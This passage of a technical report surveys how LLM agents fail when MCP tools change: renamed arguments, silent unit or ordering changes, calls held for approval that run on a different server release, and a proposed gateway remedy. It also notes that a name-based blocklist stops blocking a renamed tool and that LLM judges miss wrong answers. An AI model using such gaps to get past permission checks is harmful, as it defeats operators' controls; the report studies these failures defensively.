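For the payment, one check would be to look up who has the phone number now. With these checks, accuracy after the changes was 70.6%, slightly better than without memory, and each success cost about a quarter less. For a saved tool call, a natural check would be to compare a fingerprint of the tool's current definition with the one saved with the call. This would need no model call, but even a corrected comma in the description would make the agent work out the procedure again.

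In *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask what happens when a tool changes but a user's agent still has memories and habits built around the old interface. This is the closest case to a renamed argument, and they describe it as untested. In their example, a statistics service begins to require the argument `method="pearson"`. A light user's agent may recover after one failed call, but a heavy user's agent has the old call stored in its notes and in a routine for writing reports, so several workflows may fail.

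This difference between users is a hypothesis. None of the 15 benchmarks that Qian and colleagues examined did all four of the following: change a tool, keep the agent's memory across the change, measure the effects on other parts of the agent, and repeat the test for users with different histories.

### What the model learned in training

A tool provider can't update a model's weights. This hardly matters for the company's private invoice tool, which the model has probably never seen in training, but it matters for widely used software. The best measurements come from tests in which models write code for a particular version of a Python library.

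*LibEvolutionEval* (Kuhar, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models called the right functions when completing code that used any of eight libraries. CodeGen 1.0, whose training data ended in 2022, scored 56.3 on functions that the plotting library Matplotlib introduced that year, but 44.1 on those from 2023 and 41.4 on those from 2024. Its overall score on Matplotlib barely fell over the same years. StarCoder2, a model from 2024, also did poorly on old functions, scoring 38.6 on those about to be removed from Matplotlib in 2019, compared with 61.8 for that year's version overall.

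In tests of three models on two libraries, a comment stating which version the model was writing for raised scores by about one point at most, while excerpts from that version's documentation raised them by 2 to 14 points. Changing the version number of `search` from 2.3.1 to 3.0.0 would probably help just as little unless the model is also shown the new definition.

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) opens with the example of a renamed argument. The plotting library Seaborn had replaced `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, but GPT-4o-mini still wrote `bw` when asked for code for version 0.13.0. The benchmark has 328 such problems, all based on documented breaking changes, and runs the models' code to see whether it works. Most of the largest commercial models tested, from 2024 and 2025, solved 48% to 51% of the problems. Most of these models had probably seen the relevant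 versions in training, so the difficulty was in telling the versions apart.

Error messages also helped here. When Misra and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the error from a failed test and let it try again, its success rate rose from 48.5% to 63.4%. Giving it the documentation in advance raised the rate to 58.5%. But corrected code that passed the visible test still failed the hidden tests fairly often, because the model had fixed only what the error revealed.

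These models are old, and there is no comparable success rate for the latest ones. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) shows that the problem still existed with GPT-5.4. Its researchers gave the model coding tasks without documentation and built a new benchmark from those where the model's code didn't work with both the old and the new version of a library. Since they selected the tasks for failure, the benchmark can't show how common such failures are.

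### Version messages inside tool responses

An agent with an old definition still reads the responses to its calls, so a server can report a change in those responses. MCProspero's design for this, "In-Band Tool Versioning", uses three messages.

| Message | What has changed | What the model should do | Example for `search` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions Updated | Advice on using the tools | Follow the new advice without telling the user | New advice on when to search |
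| Soft Reload Available | New tools or arguments; old calls still work | Mention at a natural pause that the user can reconnect | A new optional `since` argument |
| Hard Reload Required | Old calls no longer work | Stop and ask the user to reconnect | `query` becomes `search_query` |

For the renamed argument, the last message would prevent the false "no results", but it would also interrupt the user for something the model could fix alone if the server returned an error with the new name. A forced reconnection makes more sense after a larger change, such as one that affects several tools. An agent that runs overnight would stop, because it has nobody to ask.

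Reconnecting replaces the session's tool list but not old system prompts or saved procedures. MCProspero uses a separate mechanism for agents that keep running with the system prompt they were created with. The design dates from March 2026, before MCP removed sessions, so a server that relied on sessions to work out which definitions a client had would now need another way to do so.

The design comes from a vendor, and no published test of it appears to exist. MCProspero reports that the design runs on the company's platform but gives no figures on how often models follow the messages or how many failures they prevent. A useful test would give agents a tool's old definition and compare these messages with a precise error message.

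## Changes of meaning that raise no error

If the invoice company switches `amount` from euros to cents and changes nothing else, the results of `search` still pass validation. The server returns no error, so the model doesn't get the kind of message that helps it correct a renamed argument. In *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a schema validator flagged none of the 120 agent runs in which a tool had returned false but well-formed information.

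If the provider also edits the description to "Total in cents", a model that receives the new definition can read the amount correctly. The model may misread the result if the provider forgets to edit the description, the agent has an old copy, or the definition never specified the detail that changed, as with the order of the invoices.

| Change to `search` | Result before | Result after | What might give it away |
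|---|---|---|---|
| `amount` switches from euros to cents | 1240.5 and 310 | 124050 and 31000 | Amounts far too large for this customer |
| The server leaves out older invoices | `inv_881` and `inv_702` | `inv_881` only | An earlier result, or a user who mentions `inv_702` |
| The default order becomes oldest first | `inv_881`, then `inv_702` | `inv_702`, then `inv_881` | The numbering, if newer invoices have higher numbers |

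After the last change, an agent that takes the first record as Hansen's latest invoice reports the wrong one. The missing records are also easy to overlook, because every record still in the list is correct. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, points out that partial results, unlike explicit errors, remain available for the agent to use in later reasoning.

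### An experiment with loud and quiet failures

Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured how much an error message helps an agent notice a fault. He tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks from BFCL, in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel booking service. The models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning model from the same family: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and V3, and two versions of Qwen3.

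Each model attempted each task twice without a fault and twice with each of four faults, for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials tested an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920. A fault occurred at most once per trial. Kraishan dropped the trials in which a planned fault never occurred, usually because the agent hadn't called the affected tool, and analysed the remaining 1,694.

| Condition | What the agent received | Treated as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
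|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | The normal result | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | A timeout error | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | An error that the tool was unavailable | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| "Schema drift" | An error about an unknown argument | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | A plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Kraishan's program corrupted results by changing a number by 20 to 60%, dropping an item from a list or replacing a field. A separate language model, which did not know whether there had been a fault, then read the agent's next message and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its verdict matched a human's in 85.9% of the 92 trials that both assessed.

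Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value (silent corruption) and 26.8% of trials with no fault. The no-fault figure covers only trials in which the call succeeded, so it is a false alarm rate. Compared with that rate, the rate for explicit errors was 64.5 points higher and the rate for silent corruption was 32.0 points higher, about half as much.

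If agents raise false alarms equally often with and without a fault, some of the 58.8% were lucky. The share of silent faults that agents caught because of the fault would then be

(0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268) ≈ 0.44

The same calculation gives 0.88 for explicit errors. The estimate for silent faults is rough because there were only 24 tasks, and the 95% interval around the 58.8% runs from 45.7% to 71.2%.

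Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if the environment ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. But two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time, so a recovery rate of about 60% is within normal variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the recovery rate. Silent corruption seems harmless by this measure because it only counts changes to the environment, and an agent that tells a user the wrong invoice total still leaves the database correct.

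The "schema drift" in this study was also much milder than a real rename. The tool rejected one call as if the provider had renamed an argument, then worked normally, so an agent could recover by repeating the same call with the old name. The 59.2% is therefore weak evidence of how agents cope with a lasting change. Silent corruption also lasted for only one call, whereas a provider who has switched to cents returns cents every time. Repeated calls would then give consistent results, so the 58.8% may overstate how often agents would notice a real change.

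The reasoning models noticed faults less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 9.3 points over 450 matched pairs of trials. They changed their next action more often, by 10.4 points, and recovered about equally often. Qwen accounts for much of the difference in noticing, and three pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule. A fault also counted as missed if the agent noticed it but didn't mention it, which could penalise models that do more of their reasoning outside their visible output.

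In the extra 480 trials, Kraishan told the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was what they expected. The instruction made no measurable difference. The models noticed 60.6% of silent faults without it and 59.6% with it.

### When a warning helps

In an older experiment, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Tools Fail*, gave five models arithmetic problems along with a broken calculator's answers, which had a wrong digit, the wrong magnitude or the wrong sign. The models often copied the wrong answer and did worse than with no calculator. With step-by-step reasoning, a sentence warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81%, and GPT-4's from 86% to 89%.

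Kraishan suggests that his instruction had less effect because his agents had to notice the fault in the middle of a longer task. The models in the calculator test could also check the result by working out the sum themselves, but a model can't check Hansen's invoices this way.

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced ToolMaze, the benchmark mentioned earlier in connection with error messages. It has 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task runs without faults and with four kinds of fault, which are either explicit or silent and either temporary or permanent. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 71.3% of the tasks without faults but only 6.8% with a temporary silent fault. A prompt that warned of faulty tools and explained how to respond raised its completion rate with temporary silent faults to 43.3%, and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.8% to 27.8%. Even with the warning,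 the nine models tested recovered from silent faults 37 percentage points less often than from explicit ones.

The warning told the models to consider whether the data was coherent, and most of ToolMaze's silent faults are incoherent. They include physical impossibilities, internal contradictions, irrelevant answers and missing required fields, the last of which a schema validator would catch. A negative stock count looks suspicious on close inspection, but this advice wouldn't help with a list of genuine invoices in a new order, because that list is coherent.

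In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) used faults that are harder to recognise. Their program records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats the run with one response changed. They tested five agents on twelve kinds of fault, with ten scenarios each. The agents passed 92% of the scenarios with timeouts, other errors, refused permissions or mismatched fields, but only 47.5% of those with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results. Two of the five handled an unexplained empty result correctly in one scenario out of ten. Misreading an empty result is the same mistake as telling a user that Hansen has no invoices after the server has ignored an argument's old name.

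In one scenario by Mazumder and Lia, a user asks for India's current population and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. Only the year in the response shows that the figure is old. Three agents presented it as current, while two gave a figure for 2024. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the pass rate on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten but barely changed it on stale data, because a second call returns the same old figure. Mazumder and Lia wrote the bad-data scenarios themselves and regard the pattern as a hypothesis.

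*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) offers little evidence on silent changes, although its faults include schema drift and stale data. Gupta tested timeouts, rate limits and partial responses separately, but tested schema drift and stale data only in a mixture with the others. At the mixture's stated settings, the two together would affect about 5% of calls. Agents succeeded in 77 of 80 runs with the mixture, compared with 79 with timeouts alone, 78 with partial responses alone and 75 with rate limits alone. The models were Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, both now old.

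### Whether the agent had any evidence

He and colleagues recorded when each agent first saw something that contradicted the false information, because an agent can't overlook evidence it never received. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, in a simulated shop and a simulated airline. In every case, the agent could have found the contradiction through its normal tools before using the false information.

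In one of their faults, the airline's tool confirms a change to a reservation without making it. The agent can discover this by looking up the reservation again. Agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of the 141 runs in the main set, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 17 of these 101 runs, the agent had already seen the unchanged reservation. In the other 84 (83%), it had seen nothing that contradicted the tool when it relied on the confirmation. It saw the reservation afterwards in 27 of those runs and never saw it in 57.

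Whether an agent checked the reservation seems to depend on its habits as well as its ability. GPT-5.6-luna saw the unchanged reservation before relying on the confirmation in all 29 of its runs, and the fault misled it only once. GPT-5.6-terra, from the same family, saw the reservation in time in 2 of 25 runs and relied on the false confirmation in all 25. The interface also mattered, as removing a cue to read the reservation back raised the number of agents that accepted the false confirmation from 76 to 115 out of 115.

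Agents sometimes miss an error even when the response contains the evidence for it. Another fault moved the return date of a round trip so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same response, and agents accepted the impossible date in all 149 runs.

Other changes leave almost nothing to catch, such as the unannounced cut in the default `limit` from 20 to 5. Suppose a search for Hansen returns five invoices, and that 10% of customers have exactly five invoices and 60% have at least five. A result with five records was a one-in-ten event before the change and is a six-in-ten event after it. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the default has changed become

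new odds = old odds × (0.60 / 0.10)

If the odds of a change were 1 to 1,000 before the search, they are now 6 to 1,000, too low to justify interrupting the user. If three unrelated customers in a row have exactly five invoices, the odds reach 216 to 1,000, and a fourth makes a change more likely than not. An agent that looks up one customer per conversation never sees enough results to draw that conclusion, but the host handles many conversations and could detect the pattern.

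If `amount` changes from including sales tax to excluding it, an agent may not be able to detect the change even from a long series of results. Most amounts are about as plausible under one rule as under the other, so the ratio in the formula stays close to 1. A stronger model reading the same numbers has no more evidence than a weaker one. It would need another source, such as the invoice or a total the user remembers.

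Providers can supply some of this evidence. A `unit` field in every record would show the switch to cents, just as the year could have shown that the census figure was old. A count of all matching invoices would show that the list had been shortened. `search` returns a bare array, so the provider can't add a count without changing the result's shape, which is a good reason to return an object from the start.

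### Whether stronger models notice more

Some evidence suggests that better models will be harder to mislead. The larger models in the calculator test rejected most wrong results, even for equations they couldn't solve themselves. But Zhu and colleagues found that among the six open-weight models in ToolMaze, a tenfold increase in size was associated with 17.9 points more success on fault-free tasks and only 4.9 points more recovery from faults.

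The best recent test, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues in *RITE* (October 2026), starts from the problem of tools changing after developers have built an agent around them. In their example, a profile tool describes a fan of local football videos as interested in "local sports". After an update gives too much weight to one video that mentions blockchain tokens, the tool returns "blockchain" instead. This label is valid, but it misdirects every later recommendation.

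In one experiment, researchers replayed recorded e-commerce workflows up to one of 167 chosen points, then gave the agent the correct value, a plausible wrong value without an error, or an obvious failure, and let it finish the task. The agent could get the correct value by calling the original tool again. Ten models completed 72% to 83% of the tasks when given the correct value, 51% to 56% after an obvious failure, and 28% to 40% when given the plausible wrong value.

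Claude Opus 4.8 detected the most silent errors, 33.6%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 28.0%. The other eight models detected 21% to 26%. These rates are lower than Kraishan's partly because an agent had to both report a suspected error and act on it. By the same standard, the models detected only 47% to 59% of the obvious failures. Even the two strongest models missed about two thirds of the silent errors, although a single extra call could have exposed them.

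Agents noticed 34% of wrong numbers, but only 10% of categories that were too broad or too narrow, such as a general product type in place of a specific one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents notice a wrong category only if they consider the context.

When told to treat every tool result as potentially unreliable, three models noticed more errors and repeated more calls, but their success rates rose only modestly, and Opus 4.8's didn't rise at all. Noticing an error was often not enough because the agent didn't follow it up. When the agent had noticed an error, 65.5% of runs succeeded if it called the original tool again and 38.7% if it didn't.

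These results may understate what the newest models can do, since none of the studies covers those released this autumn. In other ways the test was easier than real use. After a lasting change to a tool, calling it again returns the same misleading value. Zhang and colleagues also left out values that were once correct but had become outdated, because an agent would need earlier or dated evidence to recognise them.

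A host could ask a second model to check the agent's answers, but that model also needs evidence to check them against. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) replaced one argument in an agent's first call with a wrong but valid value, such as Manchester for London. This resembles a tool that has begun to interpret an argument differently. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, as measured by a program that had the correct values. A panel of three language models judged the same answers, and by their judgments the share rose by only 2.5 points. The judges had a description of each task, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", but not the data needed to check the answer.

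## When a tool changes between the model's decision and the call's execution

Even a very capable model can't adapt to a tool that changes after it has written its call, because the host doesn't normally consult the model again before the call runs. The host may hold the call while a person decides whether to approve it, or resend it after a lost connection. If the provider replaces the tool in the meantime, the new version receives arguments that the model chose for the old one.

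A pending call is one that the model has written but no server has executed. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) describe a failure of pending calls that they call schema-epoch drift. They define an epoch as a tool's definition together with the program and settings behind it. Drift occurs when a call written under one epoch runs under another that gives the same arguments a different security effect, such as making something public. Drift can occur even if the tool's definition stays the same.

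### How long a call can stay pending

Most calls run almost immediately, but one that needs approval can wait much longer. Temporal, which makes software for long-running workflows, describes an agent that can wait for approval for hours, days or indefinitely. A program that runs Claude Code without a user at the terminal can pause it at a tool call and resume it later. Anthropic sets no time limit on the pause, and the saved session stays on disk for 30 days by default. The program gets the call's identifier, the tool's name and the arguments. If the tool is unavailable when the session resumes, Claude Code reports this and doesn't run the call. A tool that kept its name but changed its behavior would pass this check.

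OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to its library for building agents, leaves this problem to developers. It recommends that they save a version number for their code with the paused run and resume the run with matching code, installing two versions of the library side by side if necessary. This covers changes to the developer's program, but a remote MCP server can still change while the run is paused.

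An MCP call can also be left pending when the server needs more information. The server might respond with the question "Delete 3 files?", and the client then sends the original call again with the user's answer. Since the July revision, any copy of the server can process this second request, including one running a different release. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* lets the server attach a block of data that the client must return unchanged. To prevent misuse, the specification recommends that this block include the user's identity, a short expiry time and an identifier for the original request. A provider could add the server's release number so that a different release would reject the answer, but this works only if that release has code to check the number.

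### One omitted field on GitHub

GitHub's MCP server has a `create_repository` tool with an optional `private` argument. Until June 2026, a call that omitted the argument created a public repository. *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* (SamMorrowDrums, 2026) changed the default to private because automated workflows could accidentally expose source code and configuration. Version 1.4 includes the change, and GitHub states the new default in the tool's definition.

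| `private` | Version 1.3 creates | Version 1.4 creates |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted | A public repository | A private repository |
| `true` | A private repository | A private repository |
| `false` | A public repository | A public repository |

This is a safer default, and GitHub documented it where a model would read it. (GitHub raised only the minor version number, although an omitted argument now has the opposite meaning.) The danger arises when a call written for version 1.4 reaches version 1.3:

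1. The host loads the tool definitions from version 1.4.
2. A user asks for a private repository named `project-x`. The model reads that private is the default and correctly writes `{"name": "project-x"}`.
3. The host holds the call and asks the user to approve it.
4. The operator of the server goes back to version 1.3.
5. The user approves the call, and version 1.3 creates a public repository.

The call is valid under both versions, so the server returns no error. If the model had written `private: true`, the repository would have been private under either version. Kim and Kang confirmed this with the unmodified servers, using a recorder that captured each server's request to GitHub without creating a real repository.

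The same thing can also happen during a gradual rollout, when old and new copies of a server run side by side. Kim and Kang put two copies of each version behind a router that ignored the contents of calls. Every call written from version 1.4's definition that reached a 1.3 copy produced a request for a public repository. If a router chose among the four copies with equal probability, independently for the tool list and the call, a quarter of all calls would combine the new definition with the old handler.

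The mismatch disappeared when the router sent all of a client's requests to the same copy. Sessions in the Model Context Protocol required this kind of routing, but the protocol dropped them in July, so an operator who wants to keep a client on one version during a rollout now has to arrange that separately.

In a second deployment, a gateway had saved the definitions from version 1.4 in its catalogue. Before the held calls ran, Kubernetes, which manages the copies of a server, replaced all four copies with version 1.3. Every held call then produced a request for a public repository, although the tool's name and the server's address had not changed.

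### Changes behind an identical definition

Kim and Kang found a similar reversal in Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud. The newer version turned off public network access by default, while the older one turned it on. Even setting this option explicitly may not help, because the older version doesn't use it.

In three more cases, the relevant definitions were identical. An older version of the reference Git server treated an argument as a command option and created a file, while the newer version rejected the same call. An older version of DBHub, a database server, changed a database that was supposed to be read-only, and the newer version refused to do so. After a reconnection, a call to OpenClaw for a list of tasks returned another session's task. The first two differences come from security fixes, so operators have good reason not to run the old versions, but a rollback could restore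 those versions.

A host that compares definitions before it runs a call would miss all three. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* describes such a comparison in a library for building AI applications. The library checks fingerprints of a tool's schemas before an approved call continues. GitHub's change added a default to the schema, so the same check would catch it if the host compared the definition from the copy that was about to run the call. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) tested a change of behaviour behind an identical schema, and it got past every rule compared, including pinning.

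### Twelve held calls

Kim and Kang tested whether a commercial agent would behave the same way by running GPT-5.6-sol in OpenAI's Codex with a made-up tool. The tool's first definition included a default recipient for messages, used when a call named none. The model wrote a call without arguments, and Codex waited for permission to run it. While Codex waited, the server changed the default recipient and notified Codex that the tool list had changed.

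Codex kept the original arguments, and all 12 held calls went to the new recipient. Six control calls, for which the tool stayed the same or changed compatibly, had the original effect. Two more, under a strict check, stopped without any effect. The experiment shows that this failure can occur in a real product even when the host receives a change notification. However, a test with a single made-up tool can't show how often the failure occurs, and Kim and Kang give no estimate for ordinary use.

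Instructions to the model help only a little. In another test, the researchers prompted the model to write out safe values instead of relying on defaults. Nine of 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one whose definition the model had seen. Their arguments were safe, but this protection depends on the other release interpreting them the same way. When the researchers prompted the model to reread the definition, the host didn't fetch the list again in any of eight trials.

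### Approvals that expire for other reasons

Security engineers call the general problem time-of-check to time-of-use, a gap between verifying something and acting on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies the gap between two calls, as when an agent reads a calendar and books a meeting after someone else has changed it. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) covers web pages that change after an agent has chosen what to click. Both papers deal with changes in the agent's surroundings, whereas in Kim and Kang's main cases a different program interprets the call, even if the surroundings stay the same.

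*Approved Too Late* (2026) studied how long approvals remain valid by re-evaluating proposed actions in five simulated control systems after conditions had changed. With the same delay setting, the share of verdicts that changed ranged from 5.3% to 48.4% across the systems. An approval's age alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it is still valid, and a fixed time limit would suit some systems much better than others.

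Two designs tie an approval to the circumstances in which someone gave it. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rechecks those circumstances just before the action. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, the system identified 15 approvals that later changes had invalidated. It held 14 of the actions and compensated for one that had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked anything, so the result illustrates the method but doesn't show that it beats other kinds of recheck. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) limits each approval to a single execution. An approval to pay an invoice lapses if the company then blocks the vendor, or if the adapter that connects the agent to the payment system changes.

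Asking again whenever a tool's version changes would have prevented the public repository, but it would also stop calls that the new version handles the same way, such as the one with `private: true`.

### Formation-consistent dispatch

Kim and Kang's remedy, formation-consistent dispatch (FCD), ties each call to the tool version the model wrote it for. It can also allow another version to run the call under strict conditions. A gateway between the host and the servers enforces these rules.

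1. The gateway attaches a signed credential to each tool definition, which identifies the definition and the exact version of the program behind it. The host keeps the credential and shows the model only the ordinary definition.
2. When the model writes a call, the host stores it with the credential from the list that the model had read. The stored record may also name one successor, a version that may run this call if the original is gone.
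3. When the call is ready to run, the gateway checks the credential and uses the original version if it is still available.
4. To retire a version, the operator first stops sending it new work. Retirement is complete only when every call it has accepted is finished and no outcome is uncertain.
5. If the original version retires before the call runs, the gateway may use the successor in the record. If there is none, it rejects the call. The agent must then write a new one, and the user may have to approve it.

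The wait in step 4 prevents two versions from acting on the same request. If `create_repository` times out, the old version may have already created the repository or may still create it, so a gateway that switched to the successor immediately could cause a second attempt. In 20 trials, Kim and Kang removed the route to a version while it had a call in progress. A simpler design that switched as soon as the route disappeared ran the successor every time, while FCD refused every time.

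Step 2 requires the successor's exact program, configuration and safety evidence to be in the record when the model writes the call. In a test with GitHub versions 1.4 and 1.5, all three calls that named 1.5 as a successor ran on 1.5 after 1.4 had retired. When the same evidence was issued only after three calls had been written, none of them ran, although new calls did. An emergency fix that the provider builds while a call is pending therefore cannot run that call.

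The rule exists because a person who approved specific versions didn't approve a later one, however safe it is. That makes sense for a security team that reviews each build, but a user who only wants a private repository probably doesn't care which version creates it. Kim and Kang accept that an organisation could instead approve any future version whose effects stay within agreed limits, a broader permission that doesn't need their rule.

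### When a successor is acceptable

A successor may run a particular call only if its effects stay within what the user or the organisation approved. For a call *i* and a successor version *v*, the condition is

E(v, i) ⊆ S(v, i) ⊆ C(i)

E(v, i) is the set of relevant effects that the version would have if it ran this call. S(v, i) is a summary of its possible effects, which a program derives from the source code. C(i) is the contract for the call, the set of effects that the approval permits. The condition E(v, i) ⊆ S(v, i) ⊆ C(i) means that the summary must include every relevant effect the version would have, and the approval must permit every effect in the summary.

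For the repository, the contract permits creating `project-x` in the user's GitHub account only as a private repository. FCD rejects version 1.3 as a successor if the call omits `private`, because the summary for that version then contains a public repository, which the contract doesn't permit. If the call contains `private: true`, the summary contains a private repository and FCD can accept the version. FCD can therefore accept a release for one call to a tool and reject it for another.

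Software checks that the contract covers every effect in the summary (S ⊆ C), but human reviewers have to ensure that the summary includes every effect of the tool (E ⊆ S). For each tool, someone has to write a profile that specifies the required structure of the source code, the arguments the analysis covers and the effects it looks for. If the reviewer overlooks an effect, the summary omits it too, and the check against the contract can pass when it should fail. A second process regenerates each summary, which can reveal tampering or an inconsistent result, but it can't reveal a mistake in the profile because it uses the same source and profile.

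An additional check compares the functions the code calls with a list a reviewer has approved. Kim and Kang added new file, network and process calls to the reviewed parts of four servers, and the check rejected all 12 additions. The check can't detect a change in how the code uses functions already on the list, so detecting such a change depends on the rest of the profile.

### Four policies for six pending calls

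Kim and Kang compared four policies in the GitHub case. The agent wrote six calls under version 1.4, and all six were approved. Three contained `private: true`, and the other three omitted the argument. Version 1.4 was then retired, leaving only version 1.3.

| Policy | Calls with `private: true` completed | Calls without `private` completed | Calls to write and approve again | Public repositories requested |
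|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact pinning: run only on 1.4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Block the whole release | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Approve the whole release | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Check each call (FCD) | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 | 0 |

Exact pinning and blocking the whole release prevented the harm but also stopped the three harmless calls. Approving the whole release completed every call but requested three public repositories that the approvals didn't permit. FCD completed the harmless calls and asked for new approval only where the meaning had changed.

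These results follow almost directly from the rules, and three repetitions of two calls can't show how much work FCD would save in practice. The saving over exact pinning depends on how often operators retire a version while calls are pending, and on how many of those calls mean the same under the successor. An operator can also avoid the problem by hiding the old version from new callers and keeping it running until the pending calls are done. That is much simpler if approvals take minutes, but less attractive if they can take weeks or if the operator is retiring the old version because of a security flaw.

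### Costs and coverage

On a single machine, the record and credential check added about 0.03 milliseconds to a typical call, and a final check of the program's identity added about 0.3. In a setup spread over three machines, the delay was about 10 milliseconds when calls arrived one at a time. With 32 calls at once, the protected system handled 62.7% as many requests per second as an unprotected one. These slowdowns don't matter for a call that has waited an hour for approval, but they could for a busy service that sends every search through the gateway. If the gateway can't reach its record of versions, calls stop.

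FCD didn't noticeably change how models called the tools. Kim and Kang gave three models 100 prompts each, with and without FCD, and the number of correct calls differed by at most one.

Writing and reviewing the profiles takes the most effort. Kim and Kang wrote four, each for one operation on one server, and tried them on 32 official releases. The profiles produced a usable summary for 29 without edits. The other three were DBHub releases in which the developers had moved code between modules, so the system passed them to a person. Kim and Kang checked 13 of the 29 summaries against the behaviour of the running server and the other 16 against a separate analysis of the source code, which could miss some of the same things.

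The 29 of 32 result is also a poor guide to how long a profile would last elsewhere, because the researchers chose releases around known changes. Four operations is a small sample when the official registry has more than 20,000 servers, many with several tools. A profile also requires the source code, which an outsider usually can't get for a commercial hosted service. Without a profile, a host can still use exact pinning or have a person review a particular successor.

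Even an exact version may not identify everything that affects a tool. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated calls to tools on 16 servers over eleven weeks and found seven tools whose behaviour had changed although the recorded server versions had not. A server often depends on an outside service that can change independently. Kim and Kang require the operator to include the versions of such services, along with settings that affect security, in the signed description of each release. If the operator leaves one out, the gateway treats different behaviours as the same version.

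The four profiles also cover only security effects, such as who can see a repository or whether a call writes to a database. A similar profile for `search` would record that it reads the company's invoices and changes nothing. A pending search for Hansen's invoices could then run on a version that returns amounts in cents, because that version reads the same records and stays within the contract.

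## Where fixed code around the model fails

When a tool returns 124050 instead of the expected 1240.5, a model might detect that the bill is too large, but deterministic code will catch the error only if a programmer wrote a check for that mistake. An agent system contains such code wherever a program, rather than the model, handles a tool's name or its result.

### Parsers, scripts, workflows and rules

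| Code | What it does | A change that breaks it | What the model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result parser or typed client | Copies `amount` from each record into an invoice object | `amount` becomes `total` | An error if the host passes it on, or a zero if the parser fills in missing fields |
| Script the model wrote | Adds up 300 invoices and prints the sum | `amount` switches from euros to cents | Only the sum |
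| Saved workflow | Finds Hansen's latest invoice every Monday and emails a reminder | `search` starts to list the oldest invoice first | Usually nothing, because no model is running |
| Permission rule | Blocks `delete_invoice` | `delete_invoice` becomes `remove_invoice` | A successful call |

A typed client turns a tool's result into an object with fixed fields, so that other code can use `invoice.amount`. If the provider renames the field, a strict parser stops with an error. The fault is in the parser, so the model can't fix it by changing its arguments, but it may be able to read the text copy of the result instead. A lenient parser puts a zero in the empty field and continues without an error.

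*Who Broke Me?* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind from ordinary software. A chatbot plugin that runs polls about coffee shops used the JavaScript library lodash to pick three random venues. A later version of lodash ignored the number and returned one venue instead of a list of three. JavaScript accepts extra arguments, so the call still ran, and the plugin stored an empty list. Six of the plugin's tests failed, but the error messages named only the test file, not lodash.

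Scripts that a model writes are safer in one respect, because the model reads the current definition as it writes them. But the tool's results go to the script, which may pass only a summary to the model. Suppose the script uses `invoice.get("amount", 0)` and a provider is gradually replacing `amount` with `total`. If a tenth of the records already have the new name, the script counts them as zero and prints a plausible sum. A model reading the records itself would probably have noticed the two names.

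If the provider removes a tool, a saved workflow fails visibly because the server returns an "Unknown tool" error and the workflow stops. The reversed order in the table is worse, because the workflow sends Hansen a reminder about an old invoice every Monday until somebody complains.

### Permission rules tied to names

In many hosts, a rule about tool names is the last check before a call runs. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) used language models to find and classify 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. Of these, 77.2% had controls for switching servers or tools on and off, but only 37.2% had a step that holds a call until a person approves it. The study didn't test how these controls respond when a tool changes.

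The effect depends on whether the rule lists the tools that an agent may use or the tools that it may not.

| Change by the provider | Rule that permits listed tools | Rule that blocks listed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Renames a listed tool | Stops calls it used to permit | Permits calls it used to stop |
| Adds a tool | Stops calls to it | Permits calls to it |
| Changes what a listed tool does | Still permits it | Still stops it |

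A list of permitted tools fails more safely than a list of blocked tools when names change. The user notices that something no longer works and updates the list. If a blocked tool is renamed, the list no longer blocks it, and nobody gets a message.

Neither kind of list helps when a tool keeps its name but changes its effects. *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12* (Caldeira, 2026) demonstrates how little a tool's name conveys. Two servers each offer a banking tool named `transfer_funds`, one with a strict input schema and one with a loose one. The gateway in front of them has a single rule permitting `transfer_funds`, which covers both.

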